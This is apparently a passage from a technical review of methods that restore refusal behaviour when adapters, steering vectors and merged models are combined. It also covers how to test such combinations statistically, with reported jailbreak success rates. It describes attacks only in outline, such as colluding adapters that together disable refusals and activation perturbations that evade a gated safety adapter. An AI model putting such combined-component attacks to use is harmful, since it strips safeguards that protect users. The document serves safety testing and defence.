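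Neither study added another component after the repair. In the safety-margin example, a request scores 10 and the model refuses above 6. Halving the component that lowers the score by 2.5 leaves the request at 8.75, and adding the second component, which lowers it by 2.0, brings it to 6.75. Any third component that lowers it by 0.75 or more undoes the repair. A deployer could instead turn down the whole combination. Running both original components at 80% strength gives a score of 6.4 if their effects add, but it weakens both components rather than one. Either way, the deployer has to retest after every addition.

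### Combining a domain expert with an aligned model

Some domain experts never had safety training, so they have no safe earlier version to return to. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, take the missing safety behavior from a chat model built on the same base. Their method, MergeAlign, uses two task vectors, one for the expert (the domain vector) and one for the chat model (the alignment vector). In its simplest form, the method interpolates between the two:

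$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{domain}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{align}}.$$

The 2024 preprint *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* applies MergeAlign to Llama-3 models specialized in medicine and finance. It reports substantial safety gains with little or no loss on domain benchmarks, and safety scores similar to those of a strongly aligned model. It also reports that MergeAlign balanced knowledge and safety better than further safety training did.

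Because the weights sum to one, the result is a weighted average of the expert and the chat model. Hammoud and colleagues tested this kind of average on a chat model and two specialists, and the merged model was less safe than any of the three. This suggests caution about adding a second expert. Thakkar and colleagues describe merges of one expert with one aligned model, so a deployer who adds another expert needs to test the new merge from scratch.

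The preprint leaves tests on domain-specific safety benchmarks to future work. A medical model could refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still recommend a dangerous dose. Zhou and Rodolà found that dilution removes broad misbehavior sooner than the narrow harmful behavior an adapter was trained on, so general benchmarks may make this kind of repair look more complete than it is.

### Repairing only the layers that drift

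Averaging whole models weakens useful changes along with harmful ones. SafeMERGE tries to limit this by repairing only some layers. It needs the task adapter, a safety adapter, and the weights of both the chat model and its base model. Djuhera and colleagues trained the safety adapter on between 100 and 2,500 public examples of harmful requests with safe answers.

For each layer, the method subtracts the base weights from the chat model's weights to get $V$, the change that chat and safety training made. It then projects the task adapter's update $U_{\text{task}}$ onto $V$ and computes $\rho$, the cosine similarity between the update and its projection:

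$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\langle U_{\text{task}},\, CU_{\text{task}}\rangle}{\lVert U_{\text{task}}\rVert\,\lVert CU_{\text{task}}\rVert}.$$

A low $\rho$ means that the task update lies mostly outside the directions of the earlier training. If $\rho$ is below a threshold, the method blends the task update with the safety adapter's update $U_{\text{safe}}$ for the same layer:

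$$U_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,U_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{safe}}.$$

Layers above the threshold keep the task update unchanged. The best thresholds were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

As the table above shows, SafeMERGE gave fewer harmful answers and was more accurate at mathematics than merging with the chat model, on all four models. On three of them it was also safer than the original chat model, presumably because the safety adapter adds new refusal training. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data is simpler and did nearly as well, with 7.5%, 12.5%, 13.7% and 12.5% harmful answers on the same four models and accuracy within about a point of SafeMERGE's. But it requires retraining the task adapter, while SafeMERGE can repair a finished one.

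The measure used to pick layers matters a lot. When Djuhera and colleagues used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful.

The formula gives the same score to an update that reinforces the earlier training and one that undoes it, because reversing the sign of an update also reverses its projection and leaves $\rho$ unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues, however, describe the test as flagging updates that are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. The method still worked, which suggests that the harmful updates in these experiments were mostly orthogonal.

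The blind spot matters more when a deployer adds adapters together. Suppose a layer has just two weights and $V = (1, 0)$. One adapter's update is $(1, 0.9)$ and another's is $(-0.9, 0.8)$. Their $\rho$ values are 0.74 and 0.75, so both pass a threshold of 0.7. Their sum is $(0.1, 1.7)$, which fails with a $\rho$ of only 0.06, but checking each adapter separately would leave the layer unrepaired. A deployer should therefore apply the layer test to the sum of the task updates. The deployer should also retest the repaired combination, because the SafeMERGE experiments covered only one task adapter at a time.

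### Keeping safety weights separate during a merge

*LED-Merging* protects safety while the merge is taking place. The name stands for location, election and disjoint merging, which are the three steps of the method. The location step scores how important each weight is for a task by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\theta \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\,\right|.$$

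Each weight's score estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. The election step puts a weight on a parent model's list only if it scores highly in both the base model and that parent. The disjoint step removes any weight that appears on more than one list. The method then adds each parent's task vector to the base model, only at the weights still on that parent's list.

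The researchers merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a mathematics model, a coding model, or both. The table shows the attack success rate on two benchmarks and the scores for mathematics and code, in percent.

| Model | HarmBench ASR | SorryBench ASR | GSM8K | HumanEvalPack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 | 3.7 |
| Mathematics model alone | 42.0 | 50.6 | 79.0 | – |
| Coding model alone | 61.3 | 90.4 | – | 42.7 |
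| LED: chat and mathematics | 21.0 | 11.3 | 49.9 | – |
| LED: chat and coding | 14.8 | 10.2 | – | 37.8 |
| LED: all three | 20.8 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 36.6 |
| Task arithmetic: all three | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| TIES: all three | 41.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 30.3 |

With all three parents, the merge was still slightly safer than the chat model. But adding the mathematics model to the merge of chat and coding raised the HarmBench ASR from 14.8% to 20.8%, so testing only the smaller merge would not have shown how safe the larger one was. A similar experiment with 13-billion-parameter models gave mixed results. The HarmBench ASR fell from 13.8% and 14.8% for the two smaller merges to 4.0% for the merge of all three parents, while the SorryBench ASR rose from 11.8% and 15.1% to 17.1%.

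Merging with LED greatly reduces mathematical skill. The chat and mathematics models each solve about 80% of GSM8K problems, but the merge of all three models solves 52%. The paper's summary says that the method preserves 95% of task performance, but this score is only 66% of the mathematics model's. When only the chat and mathematics models were merged, the merges made with TIES, task arithmetic and Model Stock solved between 55% and 60% of the problems, compared with 50% for LED, but each had a higher ASR. With all three parents, Model Stock had almost the same mathematics and coding scores as LED, and its HarmBench ASR of 23.3% was only slightly higher. However, it produced unusable models in some of the other experiments.

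In tests on Mistral-7B, the chat parent had an ASR of 54.8% on HarmBench and solved 50.2% of GSM8K problems, while the mathematics parent had an ASR of 46.0% and solved 75.4%. The LED merge had an ASR of 16.0% but solved 50.3%, so it lost almost all of the mathematics parent's advantage on GSM8K. Without the disjoint step, the merge solved 72.9%, but its ASR rose to 63.0%. The researchers take this as evidence of conflicts between weights that both tasks need. Deleting those weights protected refusals here, but the mathematics skill seems to have depended on them too. The merge may be safer than both parents partly because it refuses more requests of every kind, but none of the benchmarks measures false refusals.

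The disjoint step could also weaken the protection as a merge grows. Suppose the chat model's list contains weights 1, 2 and 3, and the mathematics model's contains 3, 4 and 5. Weight 3 is on both, so the chat model keeps 1 and 2. If a coding model then joins with weights 2, 5 and 6, the chat model keeps only weight 1. With the same settings, each new parent can shorten the chat model's list but never lengthen it. The tests with three parents show that safety can survive one such addition. They do not cover a fourth parent, or an adapter or steering vector added to the finished merge, so those cases need their own tests.

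### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

Steering vectors allow a more precise repair because a vector has far fewer numbers than a model. Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each vector, but most of the vector's effect on the ASR remained. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, Li and Kasneci (2026) instead learn which direction to remove, represented by a unit vector $\hat q$. They remove the steering vector's component along $\hat q$ and rescale the result to the original length.

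The direction $\hat q$ starts out random. Training then adjusts it to solve

$$\min_{\hat q}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le 0.$$

The safety loss compares the steered and unsteered models on harmful requests and penalises any drop in the probability of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", within the first four tokens. The effect loss keeps the model's answers close to those under the original vector, and the last term penalises new refusals of borderline harmless requests. Each constraint has a multiplier that grows while the constraint is violated and shrinks once it holds, so nobody has to tune the balance by hand. Training used 1,844 harmful requests, plain or inside one of three jailbreak templates. For the two smaller models, training each vector took about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

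Li and Kasneci tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They used JailbreakBench requests in seven settings: plain, with each of the three templates, and with three automated attacks not used in training. The table shows the mean and worst ASR, in percent, over all vectors and settings at a multiplier of 1.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B: mean | worst | Qwen2.5-14B: mean | worst | Llama-3.1-8B: mean | worst |
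|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

The learned correction made both Qwen models slightly or substantially safer than they were without steering and brought Llama close to its unsteered level. Removing the ordinary refusal direction hardly changed the worst case on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama.

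The intended effects mostly survived. On average, the corrected vectors kept 105% of the original change in behavior on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. False refusals on XSTest rose by at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model. These results depend on the constraints. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points, and dropping both constraints raised them by 50. The correction does not repair other side effects. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by roughly six points with either the original or the corrected vectors.

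Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three behaviors, the corrected vectors raised the attack success rate (ASR) by at most five points at any strength. However, with the corrigibility vector on Llama at a multiplier of 1.5, the jailbreak that dictates the opening still raised the ASR by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 for the original vector. A corrected vector should therefore be tested again when its strength is increased.

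Li and Kasneci tested one steering vector at a time, so their experiments don't show whether a correction still works when a second vector is added. Each correction is specific to one vector. The directions learned for the three behaviors had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, so they overlapped only partly. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three directions from a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B, the rise in mean attack success rate (ASR) shrank from 10.6 points to 4.7. Training a correction for the sycophancy vector itself lowered the ASR to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

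Deployers also cannot safely assume that the effects of corrected vectors are additive. On Qwen2.5-7B, most attacks became less successful whether the researchers added the corrected vectors or subtracted them. If the effect were proportional to strength, reversing a vector would reverse the change in attack success rate. A deployer with several vectors at one layer could try learning a single correction for their sum. This would train the correction under the conditions users will meet, but the paper does not test it.

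### Steering harmful requests and leaving harmless ones alone

Instead of cleaning up a harmful vector, a deployer can add a protective one. Adding the plain refusal direction to every request works too well, because the model then refuses harmless requests or loses its other skills. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a different vector for each activation:

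$$\tilde h = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

They want $\Delta h$ to be zero for harmless requests and equal to the refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. For the first goal, they collect the activations of many harmless requests as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and find the directions in which those activations hardly vary from zero. These directions make up the null space of $H_b$. A projection $P$ onto the null space turns any harmless activation into nearly nothing, so they write $\Delta = MP$ and are then free to choose $M$. For the second goal, they fit $M$ by least squares on harmful activations $H_m$, so that $MPH_m$ comes close to a matrix $R$ with $r$ in every column:

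$$\min_M\; \lVert MPH_m - R\rVert + \beta\,\lVert MP\rVert.$$

The last term, with weight $\beta$, limits overfitting.

In two dimensions, suppose harmless activations look like $(1, 0)$ and harmful ones like $(1, 1)$. The projection keeps only the second coordinate, which is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. $M$ multiplies that coordinate by the refusal vector $r$, so harmful requests get the full vector and harmless requests get none of it.

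Sheng and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of jailbreak applied to 100 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, as judged by GPT-4o, and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered.

| Model | Attacks failed: no steering | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer | Harmless answered: no steering | Plain refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
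| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 4.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 82.0 | 6.0 | 79.2 |

AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many attacks as the plain vector and caused at most three more false refusals per hundred questions. With AlphaSteer, accuracy on GSM8K stayed within three points of the unsteered model's, while the plain vector reduced it to 1% on Qwen and 0% on Gemma. An earlier method that adds the refusal vector only when activations pass a threshold failed every mathematics problem on all three models. The researchers attribute this to the method misclassifying mathematics problems as harmful requests. AlphaSteer did worst on Llama against requests written in a cipher, 37% of which still succeeded.

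Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on unmodified chat models and say its effect on larger models and reasoning models is unknown. They did not combine it with an adapter or another steering vector. AlphaSteer's protection depends on where harmless and harmful activations lie, and another component can move both. If an adapter shifts every activation in the example by $(0, -0.6)$, harmful requests land at $(1, 0.4)$ and get only 40% of the push towards refusal. If it shifts them by $(0, 0.6)$, harmless requests get 60% of the push, and the model may start refusing them.

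A steering vector $u$ added earlier has a similar effect. Because the method is linear, $\Delta(h + u) = \Delta h + \Delta u$, so every request, harmful or not, gets the extra push $\Delta u$. The deployer can measure this push before running any safety test. If it is large, the obvious remedy is to recompute $P$ and $M$ from the activations of the whole combination, then test again on both attacks and harmless requests.

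### A safety adapter with a gate

A gate can make a safety adapter depend on the request in much the same way. The method in *CLEAR* (2026) multiplies the adapter's update by a score between 0 and 1:

$$h' = \left(W + g(x)\,\Delta W\right)h.$$

A small gate network computes a score, $g(x)$, from the model's activations at three layers while the model reads the prompt with the safety adapter switched off. The score then stays fixed for the whole answer. The researchers trained the gate on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, with a penalty whenever a harmful prompt failed to score clearly above a harmless one. They trained the adapter only on harmful prompts with safe answers. The table shows percentages for the gated adapter, for fine-tuning all the weights, and for a safety adapter that is always on.

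| Model and method | HarmBench ASR | Harmless XSTest questions refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unchanged | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Adapter always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| Gated adapter | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unchanged | 9.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
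| Adapter always on | 1.0 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| Gated adapter | 0.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

The gate made Llama-3 no safer than the always-on adapter. Its main benefit was in mathematics, where the model lost 1.6 points instead of 8.3. It did not help on MMLU, and on Gemma it doubled false refusals. Training the adapter only on harmful prompts may explain this, since such an adapter learns only safe answers and a partly open gate applies it to harmless questions too.

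These figures are not comparable with those for the other repairs. The unchanged Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a HarmBench ASR of 32.3% here and 21.5% in *LED-Merging*, while Xiong and colleagues measured 2% on plain requests. Differences between the studies' tests therefore change the measured ASR by as much as many repairs do.

On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the gated adapter reduced the ASR to 2% or less and hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. Larger models separated harmful from harmless prompts better, but even at 7 billion parameters the average gate scores of the two groups differed by only 0.24, so the gate mostly adjusts the adapter's strength within a narrow range instead of turning it on or off. *CLEAR* acknowledges that harmful prompts with low scores can bypass the adapter.

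Two of the experiments come close to adding another component. In one, the researchers trained the gate and adapter on a version of Alpaca-7B that had already been through safety training. Its ASR fell from 22.5% to 0.5%, while false refusals rose from 2.0% to 9.2%. This shows that the method can work on a modified model, but the gate had been trained on that model's own activations. In the other, they attacked Gemma by making tiny changes to its activations at an early, middle or final layer. The attacks' success rates were 0%, 7% and 18% against a defence based on the gated adapter, and 54%, 48% and 31% against the always-on adapter. A steering vector also changes activations, but usually by much more.

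The researchers did not add a task adapter or a steering vector after training the gate. Either one could change the activations that the gate uses and lower its score for a harmful request. The method already reads each prompt once before answering, so a deployer could partly guard against this by switching off every other component during that first reading. The gate would then get the same activations as in its original test and give the same prompt the same score. This requires keeping the original model available, so it is harder if the deployer has merged components into the weights. Even with an unchanged score, the safety adapter would still have to produce refusals while the other components are active, and only a test of the full combination can measure whether it does.

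## Why separate tests are not enough, and how to measure a combination

Two components that each pass a safety test can be assumed safe together only if they hardly interact and the deployer knows how much of the safety margin each one uses up. A low ASR for each component doesn't show how much they interact or how much margin each uses. In the safety-margin example, the components did not interact at all, but the pair still failed because each had used up at least half of the margin. Ding (March 2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, showed that adapters that look harmless individually can make a model stop refusing harmful requests when they are used together.

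General benchmark scores can't replace tests of the combination. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) measured 417 combinations of other changes: editing facts, compressing a model, and making it unlearn hazardous knowledge. MMLU accuracy poorly predicted whether one change had survived another. Edits made by fine-tuning worked better when the researchers pruned the model before editing it, but with the compression method GPTQ, editing first worked better. They did not measure refusals, but most deployers compress the models they serve, so a safety test should use the compressed model with its components attached.

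### Testing the base, each component and the pair

The basic test for two components needs four models and one set of harmful requests. These scores are invented:

| What runs | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2 |
| First component | 5 |
| Second component | 6 |
| Both | 30 |

The components add 3 and 4 points separately, so if their effects added, the pair would score 9%. It scores 30%, and the interaction, as defined earlier, is

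$$30 - 5 - 6 + 2 = 21 \text{ points}.$$

Because a higher ASR is worse, a positive interaction here means that the pair is less safe than the separate tests predict.

The combination's 30% score is reason enough to reject it, and the other three scores help the deployer decide what to change. If the first component had scored 28% by itself, the obvious fix would be to replace it. Here each component looks tolerable alone, so the deployer has to separate them, reduce their strength or protect the pair as a whole.

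An interaction is harder to measure than a single ASR because it inherits the sampling error of all four scores. With $n$ separate requests for each model, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(1-p_i)}{n}},$$

where $p_i$ is the ASR of model $i$. For 100 requests this is 5.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 32 points around the 21. If the pair had scored 14% instead, the interaction would be 5 points with a standard error of 4.9, and the test could not tell it from zero. When the four scores are similar, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many requests per model as detecting an equally large difference between two models.

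Three components have eight on/off combinations, and each further component doubles the number. A smaller design tests only the base, each component alone and the full set, which takes five models for three components and twelve for ten. It shows whether the total effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, but not which pair is responsible. If the components run in sequence, reversing their order gives another model to test.

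### Why the scale matters near 0%

An interaction measured in percentage points can appear even when neither component affects the other. Suppose the safety margins of all harmful requests follow a bell curve and each component shifts every request by a fixed amount. The base model has an ASR of 0.1%, and either component alone raises it to 1%. If the two shifts simply add, the pair's ASR is 5.9%, so the interaction is $5.9 - 1 - 1 + 0.1 = 4$ points. This interaction comes entirely from the shape of the curve. The first shift lets few additional requests succeed because few lie in the far tail, while an equal second shift reaches a thicker part of the curve and lets many more succeed.

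To allow for this, a tester can convert each ASR to its position on the bell curve, $z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example, the base is at −3.09 and each component is at −2.33. Adding both shifts to the base gives −1.56, which converts back to 5.9%. In the earlier example, the same calculation predicts 12.6% for the pair instead of 9%. Adding log-odds, another common choice, predicts 14%. The measured 30% is far above all three predictions, so most of that interaction doesn't depend on the scale.

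The correction fails when a model scores exactly 0%, because the corresponding position is minus infinity. On a benchmark of 100 requests, a model with a true ASR of 1% scores 0% more than a third of the time. A safety adapter also cannot show any benefit when the score is already 0%. Harder requests, such as jailbreaks that sometimes succeed on the base model, help with both problems by raising its score above 0%. The damage in the steering experiments was also largest under jailbreaks.

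### Too many combinations

A deployer with 20 components can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets, counting the empty one. Sending 100 requests to every subset would produce about 105 million answers. If each component can be off or set to one of three strengths, there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, configurations.

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes failures that occur only when two or more settings take particular values. The guide recommends a covering array, a short list of configurations in which every pair (or triple, or larger group) of settings takes every possible combination of values at least once. In one example, an application must run on 72 combinations of operating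 system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover every pair of choices. For ten on/off options, 13 tests cover all triples, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

For three components that are each either on or off, four configurations cover every pair: all off, only the first and second on, only the first and third on, and only the second and third on. For any two components, these include both on, both off, and each on without the other.

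For 20 components, eight configurations are enough. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the smallest possible number $n$ for $k$ on/off components as the first $n$ that satisfies

$$\binom{n-1}{\lceil n/2\rceil} \ge k.$$

Seven configurations are enough to test 15 components, and eight are enough for 35. In the construction for eight, one configuration has every component off, and each component is on in a different set of four of the other seven. Any two components are on together in at least one configuration, since $4 + 4$ is more than 7. Because their sets differ, each is also on in at least one configuration without the other.

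Testing only eight configurations has drawbacks. Apart from the empty configuration, each one switches on about 11 of the 20 components, while a real user may run two or three. A pair may appear together in only one configuration, alongside some nine other components. In ordinary software, this often does no harm. Kuhn and Kacker's guide gives the example of a faulty line of code that runs whenever pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, whatever the other settings are. But the effects of model components on refusals can cancel, so a safety adapter among the other nine could hide a dangerous pair. Averaging 11 components leaves each with only one-eleventh of its strength, which could also hide the pair. Adding them all at full strength may make the model produce gibberish, which most judges count as safe. And when a configuration of 11 fails, any of its 55 pairs could be the cause.

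Testing every pair also leaves larger groups untested. None of the four configurations for three components contains all three, so this array would miss the earlier example in which any two components are safe together but all three are not. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs. They also report that few failures need many settings at once. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures needed only one setting, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. But their evidence comes from conventional software such as browsers, servers and medical devices. In a language model, many small shifts can add up, so there is less reason to expect failures that need many components to be rare.

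### Permitted combinations and risky pairs

A deployer who controls which components run together can limit testing to the permitted combinations. A service with 12 fixed combinations needs 12 safety tests, each on a model that users will get. These tests provide the most direct evidence available, provided the software blocks every other combination and strength.

NIST's free ACTS tool can build covering arrays that leave out disallowed combinations, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*. But covering arrays save far fewer tests when only a few components may run at once. If users can run at most two of the 20, each configuration covers only one pair with both components on, so the deployer needs 190 tests. With a limit of three, each configuration covers three such pairs, and the deployer needs at least 67 tests. With a limit of five, 21 are enough.

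When a full array is impractical, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) suggests measuring what share of the possible combinations existing tests cover. If tests of 12 fixed combinations cover 40 of the 190 pairs, the deployer knows that the other 150 pairs are untested and can keep them switched off.

Another option is to rank the pairs by risk and test the worst ones. This takes only 20 sets of measurements, each recording how far one component moves the model along the refusal direction and the model's ASR under jailbreaks with that component applied. The deployer adds the two shifts in each pair and starts with the pairs that move furthest away from refusal. The steering tests by Li and colleagues support this ranking for single vectors, but nobody knows how well it would work for pairs, and it would miss damage caused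 only by the interaction between components.

The deployer can check the ranking by testing a random sample of the low-ranked pairs. Suppose the deployer tests the 30 riskiest pairs and a random 30 of the other 160, and all of the random ones pass. At 95% confidence, as many as 13 of the 160 could still be unsafe, even if no individual test gives a wrong result. Running the checks by Aharon and colleagues on each adapter beforehand also helps. Each component belongs to 19 of the 190 pairs, so one near-empty or mismatched adapter would spoil a tenth of the results.

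### What a clean result proves

A combination that gives no harmful answer to 100 harmful requests may still have an ASR of about 3%, or 300 harmful answers per 10,000 such requests. If the true ASR is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent requests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more is approximately $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

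*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. Ruling out an ASR of 1% takes 299 requests without a failure, and a clean result on all 520 requests in AdvBench still allows an ASR of up to 0.57%. That result is strong evidence that the true rate is 0.5% instead of 1%, multiplying the odds by about 14, but weak evidence that it is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, multiplying the odds by only 1.3. These figures assume that the requests resemble those that users will send and are independent, so a benchmark with ten versions of the same question provides less evidence than its size suggests.

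A well-chosen attack can be more informative than a long list of requests. Suppose a jailbreak works 90% of the time on a model with damaged refusals and 10% of the time on an intact one. In Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is intact by nine. If the jailbreak works 90% of the time on both, a failed attempt is no evidence either way. The most useful attacks for testing combinations are therefore those that the base model usually resists but a version with known damage does not.

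A model can also answer the same request differently from one run to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures with five random seeds each). The answers were labeled as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely next token, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Extra answers make each request's score more reliable, but they don't replace additional requests.

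Instability also varied with the type of request. In the same experiment, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were. A few dozen copyright requests could add a lot of noise to a comparison, so it makes sense to report them separately.

### How many requests a comparison needs

To learn whether a combination is less safe than the base model, a deployer has to compare two uncertain scores. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of requests per model is approximately

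$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Telling an ASR of 2% from one of 5% takes about 585 requests per model. With the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, the test would miss this difference about four times out of five.

*PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, is an example of such a shortage. The models had 6 safety failures in 72 cases with a special policy for adapting, and 1 in 72 without it. The difference of 6.9 percentage points was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7. The paper rightly does not claim that the policy reduces safety, but it would be just as wrong to conclude that the policy is harmless.

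Sending the same requests to the base model and the combination makes a real difference easier to detect. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds on 30 of 100 requests with the base model and 38 with the combination. A test that treats these as separate samples gives a p-value above 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose nine responses changed from safe to harmful and only one changed the other way. McNemar's test uses just these ten. If combining had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

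To release a combination, the deployer needs evidence that it is not much worse, and failing to find a difference is not enough. In a non-inferiority test, the deployer chooses the largest acceptable rise in ASR and approves the combination only if the confidence interval for the rise lies entirely below that limit. *SafeStart* (2026) uses such a test for a method that protects refusals when a server activates fewer parts of a model to save computation. The method passes if the upper end of a 90% interval for the paired change in harmful answers is below 3 points. A similar test with separate samples would need about 270 requests per model for 80% power if both models have a true ASR of 2%, and about 650 if both have a true ASR of 5%.

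The same experiment shows why missing answers should be counted separately. One model produced no final answer to 162 of 1,416 requests when it ran with only two of its usual four active subnetworks. A test that counts only harmful answers would score all 162 as safe.

### False alarms and lucky passes

Testing many pairs produces false alarms even when every test works as designed. If a deployer compares all 190 pairs with the base model at the 5% significance level and none of them differs from it, about 9.5 will look different by chance, on average. These false alarms are not independent, because every comparison uses the same base score. If the base model happens to score unusually well, many pairs will look worse at once.

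The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each pair is tested at about 0.026%. Holm's method, which *SafeStart* uses across its three models, starts at the same strict level and relaxes it slightly after each significant result. Either correction makes real problems harder to find. With 585 requests per model, an uncorrected test has 80% power to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 5%. The Bonferroni correction lowers that power to about 20%, and restoring it takes about 1,500 requests per model.

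In safety testing, missing an unsafe pair is usually worse than rechecking a safe one. A deployer can therefore screen all the pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons, then retest the flagged ones on new requests. Suppose 10 of the 190 pairs are really worse. At the 5% level and 80% power, the screen should find about eight of them and raise about nine false alarms. Retesting those 17 at the same level would clear nearly all of the false alarms, but could also clear one or two unsafe pairs.

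When many pairs are tested, some will also pass by chance. If all 190 pairs had a true ASR of 3%, about nine of them would give no harmful answers to 100 requests. A deployer who released only those nine would be releasing pairs no safer than the rest. Selected pairs need to be tested on new requests here too, because the scores used to select them overstate their safety.

### Errors by judge models

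Everything so far assumes that the judge labels each answer correctly. Suppose it catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones. The measured ASR is then

$$\text{measured} = s \times \text{ASR} + f \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

When the true ASR is low, wrong flags on safe answers dominate. With a true ASR of 1%, $s = 90\%$ and $f = 3\%$, the measured ASR is 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the flagged answers are safe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the standard correction, which solves this equation for the true rate:

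$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{measured} - f}{s - f}.$$

People have to label a sample of answers to estimate $s$ and $f$, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. In one example, with a judge that mislabels 10% of one class and 30% of the other, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than 10 points. An interval of nearly 10 points is far too wide to tell 2% from 5%.

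A judge's error rates can also differ between the models being compared. If a combination changes the style of the answers so that $f$ rises from 3% to 6%, the measured ASR rises from 3.9% to 6.8% even though the true ASR is still 1%. In a four-way test, this would look like an interaction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences when judges marked exam answers from two models. On biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Using the same estimated error rates for both models could make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. People should therefore label answers from each of the four models separately.

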